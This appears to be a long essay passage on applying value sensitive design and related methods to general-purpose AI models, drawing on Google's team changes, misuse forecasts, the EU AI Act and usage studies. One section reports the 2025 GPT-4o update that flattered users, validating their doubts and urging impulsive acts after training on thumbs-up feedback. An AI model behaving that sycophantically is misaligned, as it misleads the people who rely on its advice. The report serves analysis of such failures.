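DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is a more hopeful example. Its AlphaFold system, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, had a known use. DeepMind says it consulted more than 30 outside experts, in fields including biology, security and ethics, before releasing the code and a free database of predictions in 2021.

Those experts had something specific to judge. A biologist could explain how a wrong prediction might waste months of laboratory work, and a security specialist could consider whether knowing a protein's shape would help someone make a toxin. Nobody advising on Bard could have assessed its uses this way.

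DeepMind's consultation with experts does not show that it changed its plans. The public record, a list of people consulted followed by a successful release, can be the same whether the experts improved the plan or only approved it. The case would reach level 3 if DeepMind published an earlier release plan and identified what the experts had persuaded it to change. Until then, it is level 1 at most. It also provides little evidence about the three methods, because DeepMind did not present the consultation as VSD, CTA or RRI.

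### Google's arrangements in 2025 and 2026

Google has moved its responsibility teams several times since the launch of Bard. Early in 2024, Gennai left the Responsible Innovation team, and Google transferred about 90% of the team's staff to trust and safety, the group that deals with abuse of its services (Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*). A spokesman said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to explain how. That April, chief executive Sundar Pichai told employees that the Responsible AI teams in Google's research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (*Building for our AI future*).

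In August 2026 Google announced that it would move a responsibility unit of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy (DIGITIMES, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*, 2026). The unit's staff test whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and study the psychological effects of chatbots on users.

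Members of the unit told managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) summarises these objections from a Wall Street Journal report, along with Google's answer that bringing its responsibility teams closer together will help them shape safety across its models and products.

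Google's explanations for the 2024 and 2026 moves do not fit together well, though the people who moved in 2026 are not necessarily those who joined DeepMind in 2024. Google said it wanted these specialists close to the models in 2024, but close to each other in 2026. The Responsible Innovation team was also part of global affairs when it reviewed Bard.

The review process has become more formal. According to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), a Launch Review forum at DeepMind approves the release of each model, and other reviews cover the many applications built on these models. Before a release, staff test the model against Google's content policies and its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets "critical capability levels", thresholds beyond which a model could do severe harm without safeguards.

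In July 2026 Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that if a model reached one of these levels and Google lacked appropriate safeguards, "then we would not be launching" (Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026)). This commitment is much firmer than the voluntary reviews that employees described in 2023. But King also said that no model had yet reached that point, so Google had not yet had to delay a valuable product to honor it.

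Some of the features Google describes look like the product of a value hierarchy. Its AI agent in the Chrome browser must ask the user before it buys something or posts on social media. A second model checks the agent's proposed actions and can veto those that don't match what the user wanted. People who let Google's assistant draw on their personal data choose which sources to connect and can have their activity deleted automatically, which fits the idea of privacy as control. These features are in products that people use, but Google does not credit any of the three methods. Nor does it describe an earlier design without the features, so its engineers might have included them from the start.

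Outsiders now take part mainly as testers. Google gave the British government's AI Security Institute early access to its Gemini 3 model and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. In 2025, Google's own specialists carried out more than 350 exercises in which they tried to make its systems misbehave. Such testing can reveal dangers that no workshop would find, but testers receive a model whose purpose and general design the company has already settled. Under CTA, critics would join early enough to question both.

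Google's AGI Futures Council advises on the longer-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Its subjects are close to what RRI calls anticipation, but its members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet.

The language has changed too. Google said its previous report, the *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), followed a risk-management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, under which companies govern, map, measure and manage risks. An evaluation against a fixed threshold is easier to audit than a discussion about values, and its result can settle whether a launch goes ahead. Such an evaluation is less suited to a complaint like the one in the Bing memo, where the people harmed were artists who might never use the product.

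It is harder to tell what became of the work at Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft's assurances about specialists in product teams date from 2023 and Meta's from 2022, and neither company gave figures that an outsider could now check.

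## Which steps fail when a model's uses are unknown?

Of the three methods, VSD depends most on knowing how people will use a product. Its designers identify the people affected, work out what each value means for them, write testable requirements, and keep adjusting a product they control. The developer of a general-purpose model can do part of each step, but has the most trouble working out what each value means, because a value such as privacy can call for opposite behaviour in different uses. CTA and RRI are less tied to a single product, but they still need someone who can act on what the participants learn, and several companies usually share that power over a model.

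### Stakeholders nobody can list

The team behind the medication reminder can list the father, the daughter, the doctor's receptionist and perhaps a dozen others, then argue about whom to leave out. The developer of a model that drafts wills, marks essays and sorts insurance claims would have to add heirs, pupils and claimants, and would still miss the people affected by uses that customers find later. In *Challenges and future directions for integration of large language models*, Torkamaan, Steinert and colleagues (2024) write that earlier AI applications, unlike language models, often stayed within one task and setting. They therefore want researchers to look beyond individual use cases.

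Some stakeholders are the same whatever people do with the model. A developer can interview the users of its own chat service, the writers and artists whose work it trained on, and the workers who rate its answers. These interviews leave out people who are affected only by a particular use, such as a job applicant who never learns that a model read the application.

The underlying problem is older than these models. In *Ethics and technology design*, Albrechtslund (2007) points out that VSD promises a comprehensive account of human values, which is possible only if people use a technology much as its designers intended. Albrechtslund calls this unstated assumption the "positivist problem". Friedman and colleagues had observed that a screwdriver is good for tightening screws and poor as a ladle or a pillow, so its properties favour some activities over others. Albrechtslund answers that campers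 use screwdrivers as tent pegs and that a screwdriver can also be a weapon. The philosopher Don Ihde calls this multistability, meaning that a tool has no basic purpose and acquires one only when people use it in a particular setting. Nobody can list all those settings, so designers can anticipate only some uses.

Albrechtslund's main example comes from Friedman's own laboratory. The researchers put a large screen in an office that showed a live view of the scenery outside. People in the office did better than with a blank wall, though not as well as with a real window. But the camera also filmed passers-by. Few people object to being seen through an ordinary window, but a camera can also record, enlarge and distribute their images. Albrechtslund suggests removing the storage and zoom.

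This example partly supports VSD, because the laboratory found the problem itself. It asked both the office workers and the people outside about privacy, and both groups were concerned. The researchers could do this because they knew where the camera pointed and could find the indirect stakeholders by standing outside the building. The developer of a general-purpose model can't find indirect stakeholders this way, because the developer doesn't know where the model will be used.

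More research before launch would only partly help, because it can reduce only one of the two kinds of uncertainty that *Digital platforms and responsible innovation* (de Reuver, van Wynsberghe and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that designers could in principle remove with further study. Ontological uncertainty remains even with full information, because the people who will decide the outcome have not decided yet. The paper argues that VSD assumes the first kind, while digital platforms also face the second. A phone's operating system supports millions of apps that its makers did not write. People have advertised children and spouses for sale on eBay, which no study of online auctions would have been likely to predict.

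De Reuver and colleagues suggest that their argument may also apply to machine learning. The argument fits a rented model well, since a customer can build a new product on the model without consulting its developer. If the developer pays for twice as many interviews before launch, it will learn more about the uses people already have in mind, but nothing about uses that depend on companies that don't exist yet.

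### Privacy in three uses

Even a developer that knew every stakeholder would still have to decide what each value means for them. Three companies might rent the same model, one to offer emotional support, another to screen job applications, and a third to search records of activity on an employer's computer network for signs of an intruder. The requirements below are invented, but each is a reasonable interpretation of privacy in its setting.

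| | Emotional support | Job screening | Security logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose privacy is at stake | The user | The applicant, who may never use the model | Employees whose activity appears in the records |
| What privacy means | Control over what one has confided | The employer learns only what bears on the job | Only security staff see the records, and only to investigate threats |
| Keeping records | Delete a conversation within a day of the user's request | Keep the application and the model's assessment for a year, so that the applicant can challenge a rejection | Keep everything for a year, and let nobody alter or delete it |
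| Drawing conclusions | Notice signs of illness or despair that the user has not mentioned | Never infer illness, pregnancy or religion | Infer from unusual behaviour whose account an intruder may control |
| Telling others | Tell nobody without consent, except in an emergency | Give the recruiter the assessment and its reasons | Tell the security team without warning the employee |

The rules on keeping records contradict each other, but this is fairly easy to solve because records are kept in the software around the model, where each company can set its own rule. The conflict over drawing conclusions is harder because it concerns what the model itself has learned to do. Training the model never to infer illness from hints protects the applicant but may fail a user in despair. If the developer instead trains it to make such inferences, the applicant has to rely on the screening company to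 forbid them.

Developers can reduce the conflict by training the model to follow the instructions of whichever company deploys it. The requirement might then be that an applicant's health must not affect the assessment when the instructions forbid conclusions about health. An engineer can test this by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a hint of illness and comparing the scores. But this requirement is about following instructions, so it leaves the decision about privacy to the screening company, which may never have thought about it.

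Settings can also overlap. An employer might offer its staff a support chatbot and pass the conversations to its security team. The same conversation would fall under two columns of the table, one requiring deletion on request and the other forbidding it. Someone would have to decide which setting the employee is in, and the model's developer might not know the arrangement exists.

How badly this step fails depends on which of Van de Poel's three conceptions of privacy the developer adopts. Secrecy applies most widely, because collecting and storing as little data as possible makes sense almost anywhere. But a support service that stores nothing has no record of what the user said last week. Control is harder to apply, because the person affected may not be the one using the model. Contextual integrity defines privacy partly by the customs of the setting, so a developer who adopts it cannot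 finish the conceptual investigation until there is a setting to examine.

### How much work it would take

The work grows quickly with the number of uses. The thirteen values listed by Friedman and colleagues form 13 × 12 ÷ 2 = 78 pairs, each a possible tension. A developer that studied 1,000 uses and consulted 30 people about each would need 30,000 participants and have 78,000 pairs to consider.

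These numbers depend on several assumptions. One is that all thirteen values matter in every use. If only five did, there would be 10 pairs per use and 10,000 altogether. Another is that tensions involve only two values. Counting groups of three would add 286 per use. A third is that every use is separate and needs its own participants. Thirty participants per use is an arbitrary figure, though the workshops on the Danish dementia app involved 41 people for a single product. The count of 1,000 uses is also arbitrary and depends on how finely someone divides them. "Job screening" could be one use, or fifty if nurses, drivers and teachers each need their own.

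A frontier developer could probably afford the 30,000 interviews, which at an hour each would take sixty interviewers about three months. Analysing what people said and resolving the tensions would take much longer, but the greater difficulty is that nobody can list the 1,000 uses in advance.

Shared requirements would lower the totals. Suppose the developer settles eight of the thirteen values once for all uses. The 28 pairs among those eight then need attention only once, but each use still has 50 pairs left, ten among the other five values and forty between one of those five and a shared value. For 1,000 uses, that makes 50,028 pairs instead of 78,000, so settling more than half the values removes only a little over a third of the pairs. This assumes that the eight values mean the same thing in every use, and the privacy example suggests that some do not.

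Grouping similar uses would reduce the number of participants further. If 50 groups covered all 1,000 uses and one study of 30 people served each group, 1,500 participants would be enough. Harini Suresh and colleagues have proposed a layered way of sharing such work. But the groups would have to be based on the setting instead of the technical task. Ranking job applications and ranking network alerts may look like the same task to an engineer, but an applicant and an employee under surveillance have different claims to privacy.

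### Requirements that pass their tests

Even a precise requirement may fail to secure the value behind it. De Reuver and colleagues describe how the ride service Uber hides a passenger's name until the driver has accepted the trip, which should reduce discrimination. An engineer could easily confirm that the name stays hidden, but drivers could still discriminate by cancelling once they saw it. In a field experiment in Boston, Uber drivers cancelled more than twice as often on passengers with African American-sounding names as on those with white-sounding names. De Reuver and colleagues conclude that checking whether a platform's design embodies its values may be impossible in principle, because part of the outcome depends on users.

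Machine learning adds another difficulty, even when the use is known. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to select tax declarations for extra scrutiny. To prevent bias, the designers leave out ethnicity and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The network may still learn bias from officials' past decisions or from unrepresentative data. It may also behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote. Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias emergent, because nobody intended it, and opaque, because people may not find it by inspecting the network. Through such bias, a system can "disembody" the values that its designers built in.

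They mean systems that keep learning from their surroundings. Developers of general-purpose models usually fix the weights before release, but further post-training by a customer can also weaken behaviour that the developer trained in.

Umbrello and van de Poel propose three changes to VSD. Designers would use seven principles for socially beneficial AI as ready-made norms in the middle of the value hierarchy. One of these principles is to release a system in small steps and test it at each. Designers would also separate the values a system should promote, such as the United Nations' development goals, from those it must respect, such as human autonomy and fairness. They would promote the first as far as possible and reject any design that violates the second. Finally, they would continue VSD, including monitoring and redesign, throughout the system's life.

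This version still presupposes an application. The first of its four phases is an analysis of the context, which Umbrello and van de Poel insist designers need in order to turn values into requirements. Their example is Corona Datenspende, a German app that collected health data during the pandemic. One of their concerns was that employers or transport companies might make a voluntary app compulsory in practice. A contextual analysis can find that risk, but nobody could have derived it from a general principle of autonomy. They worked through the app's design after its release, so the example shows how someone might use their method and counts as level 1.

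Two parts of their proposal would suit a general-purpose model. A developer can set some limits without knowing the application, such as forbidding the model to recite private addresses from its training data. It can also monitor the model after release, if it can see what happens in use. Gradual release is less useful, because a successful trial in customer service is weak evidence of how the model will respond to a patient.

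### Responsibility along the supply chain

VSD assumes a design team that can change the product when an investigation finds a problem, but many AI products have no such team. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 engineers and other AI practitioners from companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought someone else in the supply chain should deal with it.

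People who worked far from the finished product felt they had little control over its effects. One compared the work to making a pipe-making machine that somebody else bought and used to make gun barrels. An engineer in the middle of the chain, who had built demonstrations of machine translation from existing parts, did not expect to check the translations for bias, assumed that the next engineer would know about the problem, and placed the final responsibility with the client. But people at the end of the chain did not always take on that responsibility. A technical lead whose company sold virtual-reality software to defence clients was glad that program managers dealt with the customers, and thought engineers should stay out of those conversations.

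Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the long-standing practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how those parts work. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but it also encourages engineers to treat anything outside their own part, including the people affected, as somebody else's concern.

Privacy and bias did get attention, but mainly in forms that fit inside one part of a system. A researcher on military AI worried about measurable bias in the weapon's software and much less about whom the customer would target with it. Other teams had contractors fill in model cards, which are short documents describing a model and its limits. A team can complete a model card, as it can play Microsoft's card game, without meeting anyone the model affects.

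The interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, because the sample was small, all but one of the participants were men, and Widder and Nafus concentrated on engineers who work at some distance from the final user. A frontier developer that runs its own chat service is closer to its users than most of the participants were. If it also hosts the model for other companies, it can set conditions for them and cut them off.

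The study also contains evidence that people far up the chain can act without knowing every use. One team removed parts of its tools that would have made it easy to turn software that detects faces into software that identifies people. Others could still build face recognition, but it would take more work. The team needed to imagine only one harmful use. Closer to the customer, another team was asked to track garment workers on video. One member watched the recordings and realised that the system would report people for resting during a fifteen-hour day, and the team kept postponing the project until the client gave up.

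The engineer who knew about the rest breaks had seen the setting, unlike the people who wrote the vision software. Knowledge and power are divided in much the same way with a general-purpose model. Its developer can change the weights but may not know the setting, while the screening company knows the setting but often cannot change the weights. In *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* (2021), Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues study VSD under such conditions and argue that the effect of divided power depends on how decentralised the system is, whether someone applies VSD at its core or its edge, when the parties can use their power, and which of the three investigations they can influence.

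Information may also fail to reach the people who need it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company using AI may not know about a risk: a supplier may keep it confidential, a supplier may not know it created the risk, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' components interact. In the third case, each supplier could apply VSD competently to its own component and find nothing wrong. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which everyone can plausibly blame another part of the supply chain.

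### The missing purpose in European law

Lawmakers faced a similar problem when they wrote the European Union's AI Act. Much of the Act regulates an AI system according to its "intended purpose", meaning the use and context its provider has in mind. Software for screening job applicants generally counts as high-risk, while software for suggesting recipes does not. A model that can do both has no single intended purpose to base the rules on.

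The Act therefore treats general-purpose models separately from AI systems, a distinction set out in *Recital 97*. The definition quoted by the European Commission covers models that can competently perform many distinct tasks and become part of many different systems. The Commission says this variety of uses is why providers of such models have their own duties, which began to apply in August 2025.

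The European Commission's *Article 53* requires model providers to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and meet their own legal obligations. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, explains that the model's provider and the system's provider can be different companies, each with its own obligations. In the job-screening example, the developer would document the model and the screening company would be responsible for its use on applicants.

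The law thus splits between two companies the work that VSD gives to one design team. This is sensible when a model has no specified purpose, since Article 53 does not require the developer to predict every use. It works less well as a substitute for VSD because Article 53 obliges the developer to tell the screening company about the model, but does not oblige the screening company to report back what applicants thought of it. In VSD, such a finding could lead the team to revisit the design. Documentation also cannot settle what privacy should mean for an applicant, though it may help the screening company raise the question.

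### Anticipation without prediction

Defenders of early intervention can reply that they never promised to predict how people would use a technology, and that RRI requires only anticipation. The political scientist David Guston has developed this idea as "anticipatory governance", which *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2013) defines as a broad capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies while this is still possible. People build this capacity by practising foresight, involving the public, and bringing social scientists together with engineers. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), Guston says that these methods may not completely solve the problem of governing technology, but can help steer it towards humane ends.

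On this view, the better test of anticipation is how quickly a developer notices a use it did not foresee and whether it can respond. Failing to foresee a particular use would not be a failure of anticipation.

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann's criticism of speculation about the future supports part of this reply. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) attacked debates about how nanotechnology might transform human beings. *Against nanoethics*, a blog post on the argument, describes the trick Nordmann saw in these debates, in which a writer begins with "if this were possible" and soon discusses the consequences as though they were on their way. Nordmann argued that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not waste it on incredible futures while present developments need attention.

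Nordmann's later discussion paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, separates preparedness from knowledge of the future. Physics students who had to run across a court and drop a ball on a marked spot often missed because they let go directly above it, even though they knew the law of inertia. Basketball players can hit the spot without needing to know the law. Firefighters rehearse for an aeroplane hitting a nuclear power station without forecasting that one will. They are preparing for accidents that can happen in the world as it is.

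Nordmann thinks it is a mistake to try to anticipate a world that new technology has transformed. The people living in it would have different experiences and values, so judging their technology by present standards would be paternalistic. Nordmann would rather treat scenarios of that world as proposals that people today can accept or reject. Nordmann quotes Guston's answer that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future to concentrate on the present may help perpetuate present injustices.

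The dispute matters less here because many troubling uses of general-purpose models are versions of things people already do. Employers monitor their staff, and criminals write convincing letters. A developer can rehearse for these uses without imagining a new kind of society, and neither Guston nor Nordmann would require it to know which will happen first.

A team can still do much of the search for stakeholders by imagining possible uses, asking who would suffer from each, and inviting organisations that represent those people. CTA is well suited to this, since van Merkerk's workshops on the lab-on-a-chip began with a device whose uses were still open and asked participants to propose some. But the participants all had some connection with medical diagnosis. With a general-purpose model, the organiser would have to choose among insurers, teachers, soldiers and any other group before the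 discussion could begin.

It does less to clarify what values mean. Comparing privacy in several imagined settings would help a team avoid adopting one definition for all of them, but the team would still need VSD's empirical investigation to learn how a real applicant or a grieving user understands privacy.

Discussing scenarios helps mainly with requirements that keep options open. A developer could require that the model accept stricter confidentiality rules from any customer, or that staff be able to withdraw a version within an hour. An engineer can test both without a list of uses. Such requirements are close to Collingridge's neglected advice to stay able to correct mistakes. However many scenarios the team has discussed, a requirement such as "never infer illness" still needs a specific context of use.

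Albrechtslund also asks designers to anticipate as many uses as they can, including those they would dislike. In the same article, he warns that people may examine a product less carefully if they believe its design method has already dealt with the ethics. A developer that had consulted 30,000 people would be especially likely to create that impression.

Anticipation depends most on control after release, because preparation is useful only if someone can still act. Sercan Sever argues in 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Why AI Can Be Considered a Blessing in Disguise* (2025) that generative AI spreads so fast that its social effects become visible much sooner than those of earlier technologies. This could shorten the wait for evidence described in the Collingridge dilemma. But rapid adoption also means the model becomes difficult to change sooner, because other companies build products that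 depend on it.

De Reuver and colleagues face the same problem with platforms. They too want designers to continue VSD throughout a product's life and to question whether they chose the right values. Yet they concede that fundamental changes are difficult after launch, and recommend small ones at the platform's edges, such as tightening the rules for outsiders who connect to it. A developer that hosts its model can make such changes for every customer at once. If it has published the weights, it can release a safer version, but copies of the old one will keep running on other people's computers.

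## How well have developers foreseen the uses of their models?

Forecasts made before release have been more accurate than we would expect if nobody could list a general-purpose model's uses in advance. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI named many of the kinds of harm that developers later found. They were much worse at judging how common each would be and what form it would take. The best-documented failure was an OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company had already discussed this risk but had no test for it.

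### The GPT-2 forecast

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a news story for several paragraphs, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses the researchers could imagine: writing misleading news, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. The researchers added that there might be other uses "we can't yet anticipate".

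The forecast changed how OpenAI released GPT-2. OpenAI held back the full model and published a much smaller one. In May it published a version about three times as large and shared the two largest with selected partners in AI and security, and in November it released the full model. It staggered the releases so that people would have time to study each version before the next came out. OpenAI gave these reasons when it made the decision, which is good evidence that its fears caused the delay. But the delay affected only who could use GPT-2 and when. OpenAI did not change the model's behaviour, and it conceded that other researchers could build their own. It also could not recall a version once it had published the weights.

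OpenAI also named four good uses: writing assistants, more capable chatbots, translation and speech recognition. All four were familiar goals of language research, and readers could learn little from them about the situations in which people would turn to a chatbot.

### What OpenAI found by 2022

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a more powerful successor to GPT-2, to developers building products. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could watch for misuse. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3, often in "different forms than we feared most".

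OpenAI feared influence operations, in which a government or political group secretly tries to sway public opinion. It therefore wrote its rules and built its detection tools mainly to catch misleading political content, along with malicious software written by Codex, its programming model. It then found customers using GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies.

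OpenAI had not anticipated some of the misuse it found, and had anticipated other kinds without expecting them to be so common. It did not say which examples were which. Spam was on the 2019 list, so OpenAI was probably surprised by the amount of it or by what people were selling. Racist role-play fits the list less well, because the list covered abuse that people would post for others to read, and someone acting out a fantasy with a chatbot may not want an audience.

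One of OpenAI's early safeguards also rested on a wrong forecast. In past influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so the company limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. It then ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger. Fake social media posts, which are usually short, were already on the 2019 list. The limit was a level 3 change, since it reached a product that customers used and OpenAI justified it with its forecast, but it seems to have protected hardly anyone.

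OpenAI's account is unusually frank for a company writing about itself, but it gives no figures for each kind of misuse, and OpenAI could report only what it had detected. A state running an influence operation has more reason and more means to hide it than a spammer selling pills. The finding that such operations were less prominent than expected is therefore weaker than the finding that spam was common.

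### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

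The cause was the reward signals used in post-training, which score the model's answers so that it learns to give more of the kinds that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

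OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its model specification discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and some of its researchers were studying whether users came to rely on the model emotionally. But its models did not have to pass a test for sycophancy before release. In a value hierarchy, the rule against sycophancy would be a norm with no requirement below it. Some expert testers also said the updated model felt slightly off. However, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who had tried it approved of it, and OpenAI decided to launch.

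Those users were direct stakeholders, and OpenAI had consulted them. This is close to Van de Poel's objection to designers who simply collect preferences, because people may like flattery and still be worse off for it. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows AI closely, told Fortune (2025) that people might make important decisions based on advice "really just meant to make them feel good about themselves".

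OpenAI counted it among its biggest lessons that users now turned to ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which had been less common a year earlier. It added that this use had not been a primary focus at the time. OpenAI was saying that the use had grown and that it had given it too little attention; it did not say that nobody had thought of it.

The company then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. If it kept these promises, the mistake changed its release process in a way that years of internal discussion had not.

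### Two forecasts from DeepMind

Other researchers had described this danger in print. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), most of them at DeepMind, listed 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* and marked each as "observed" or "anticipated". They presented the list as a first step towards responsible innovation and cited Stilgoe and colleagues, so the work is linked to RRI. But they wrote it as a group of researchers and left involving affected communities for later.

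The researchers illustrated many of the risks with short invented conversations. In one, a user feels anxious and sad and asks for therapy or a friend, and the model replies that it is a fully qualified therapist. They worried that people would credit a fluent chatbot with empathy and sound judgement, then rely on it where it could do harm. They marked this risk as anticipated. Four years later, OpenAI described emotional over-reliance as a safety concern in its own product.

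A test based on that example would have checked whether the model claimed to be a therapist. The 2025 update might have passed, because its fault was agreeing too much. Another passage in the list came closer to predicting that fault. Weidinger and colleagues compared chatbots with the recommender systems that choose which video to show next, and warned that a chatbot tuned to the same kinds of measure might leave its users worse off. Training a chatbot on thumbs-up clicks tunes it to a similar measure.

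The researchers marked all four malicious uses on their list as anticipated: disinformation, fraud, harmful code and surveillance. For surveillance, their example was a user asking the model to find criticism of the government in a pile of text. IT Brew (2025) reported in October that OpenAI had found accounts linked to Chinese government entities whose users wanted the model to help design tools for large-scale social media monitoring and write promotional material for those tools. OpenAI did not find that they had put any monitoring into practice. The researchers had correctly foreseen the purpose, but they had pictured the model reading the text itself rather than helping to design monitoring tools.

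They gave cheating in exams half a sentence, in a passage about fraud. They also excluded risks that depend on a specific application and did not attempt a full overview of uses. In discussing fairness, they acknowledged that it is difficult to identify stakeholders before anyone has defined a product, which is also a problem for value-sensitive design.

The second forecast came out in April 2024, a year before the GPT-4o update. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expected people to use assistants as counsellors and companions, and even to consult them when choosing life goals. In a chapter on appropriate relationships between people and assistants, they warned of emotional dependence and lost opportunities for personal development. They also warned that an assistant trying to meet its user's expectations might give partial or biased information.

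Some of this was hardly a prediction, since companies were already trying to build relationship counsellors and artificial friends. The researchers showed more foresight about testing. They argued that developers mostly evaluated the model by itself and needed ways to study how people interact with it. A year later, OpenAI found that its tests had been too narrow to catch sycophancy.

Gabriel and colleagues cited Collingridge as a reason to act before the consequences were certain, but said their approach "does not – and cannot" anticipate everything and that monitoring would still be needed. They consulted outside experts and recommended that others involve the people affected. Like the earlier team, they did much more anticipation than inclusion.

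The DeepMind researchers hoped that people developing assistants would use their work. Their co-authors included Helen King, who later described DeepMind's rules for launches, and Benjamin Lange and Geoff Keeling, who had written about Google's moral imagination workshops, so the ideas were familiar to people close to Google's products. But neither forecast has a documented case of someone changing a product because of it, so both are at level 1. It would also be unfair to blame the DeepMind researchers for a failure at a rival company, which could have read both reports but did not have to follow them.

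### What people use the models for

Forecasters in 2019 had no record of use to consult, but developers now have a very large one. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it. The team included OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. Automated tools sorted the messages by topic and purpose, so the researchers did not read them. The sample was 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*.

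Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. In 2019, OpenAI had predicted writing assistants but had not mentioned practical guidance, which includes tutoring, fitness plans and advice on how to do things. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%. In another breakdown, users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages and asked the model to produce something in 40%. The remaining 11% were mostly personal reflection or play.

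Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analyses conversations with its own tool, which uses Claude to summarise them and group similar ones. Analysts study the groups instead of the transcripts. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could still slip through. Even a description of a group might reveal something sensitive about a particular community. A developer that wants to learn how people use its model therefore has to accept some risk to the privacy it is supposed to protect.

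Anthropic said it had not designed Claude for emotional support. In June 2025 it published a study of emotional conversations with Claude, based on 4,459,238 randomly chosen conversations from its free and Pro plans. People were seeking emotional support or personal advice in 2.9% of them, and companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%, as ForkLog reported. In long conversations, coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship, according to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025). Those users had not come for companionship, so a designer who asked them beforehand what they wanted from Claude would not have learned about this use.

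For a second study, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health accounted for 27% of the 38,000, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%, according to the University of Michigan.

How common personal advice seems to be depends heavily on what researchers count.

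| Product and period | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to July 2025 | Messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Claude, April 2025 | Conversations driven by emotional or psychological needs | 2.9% |
| Claude, March and April 2026 | Conversations asking what to do in one's own life | About 6% |
| Claude, spring 2026 | Conversations whose main product was guidance of any kind | 11% |

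The definitions get broader from one row to the next, so the rising figures do not show a trend. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, so even the smallest share, 1.9%, comes to nearly 50 million messages a day.

The mix of uses can also change quickly. In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that people were using Claude's chat service for a wider variety of tasks than three months earlier. The Decoder noted that the ten most common tasks had fallen from 24% to 19% of use. Over the same period personal use rose from 35% to 42%, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. PPC Land attributes these changes partly to student holidays in several countries and to a Super Bowl advertisement that attracted more casual users. Developers doing a stakeholder analysis while the model was in training could not have allowed for that advertisement.

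For its June 2026 report, Anthropic sampled conversations every day instead of one week at a time. It found that personal use rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people turned from business letters and slides to medical questions, investments and emotional support. Requests for advice about sleep peaked at around five in the morning. The report also describes a shift from conversations to long tasks that Claude carries out largely on its own. Gabriel and colleagues had expected this shift, since they defined an advanced assistant as one that plans and performs a series of actions for its user. Because of the shift, chat transcripts now show less of what people do with these models.

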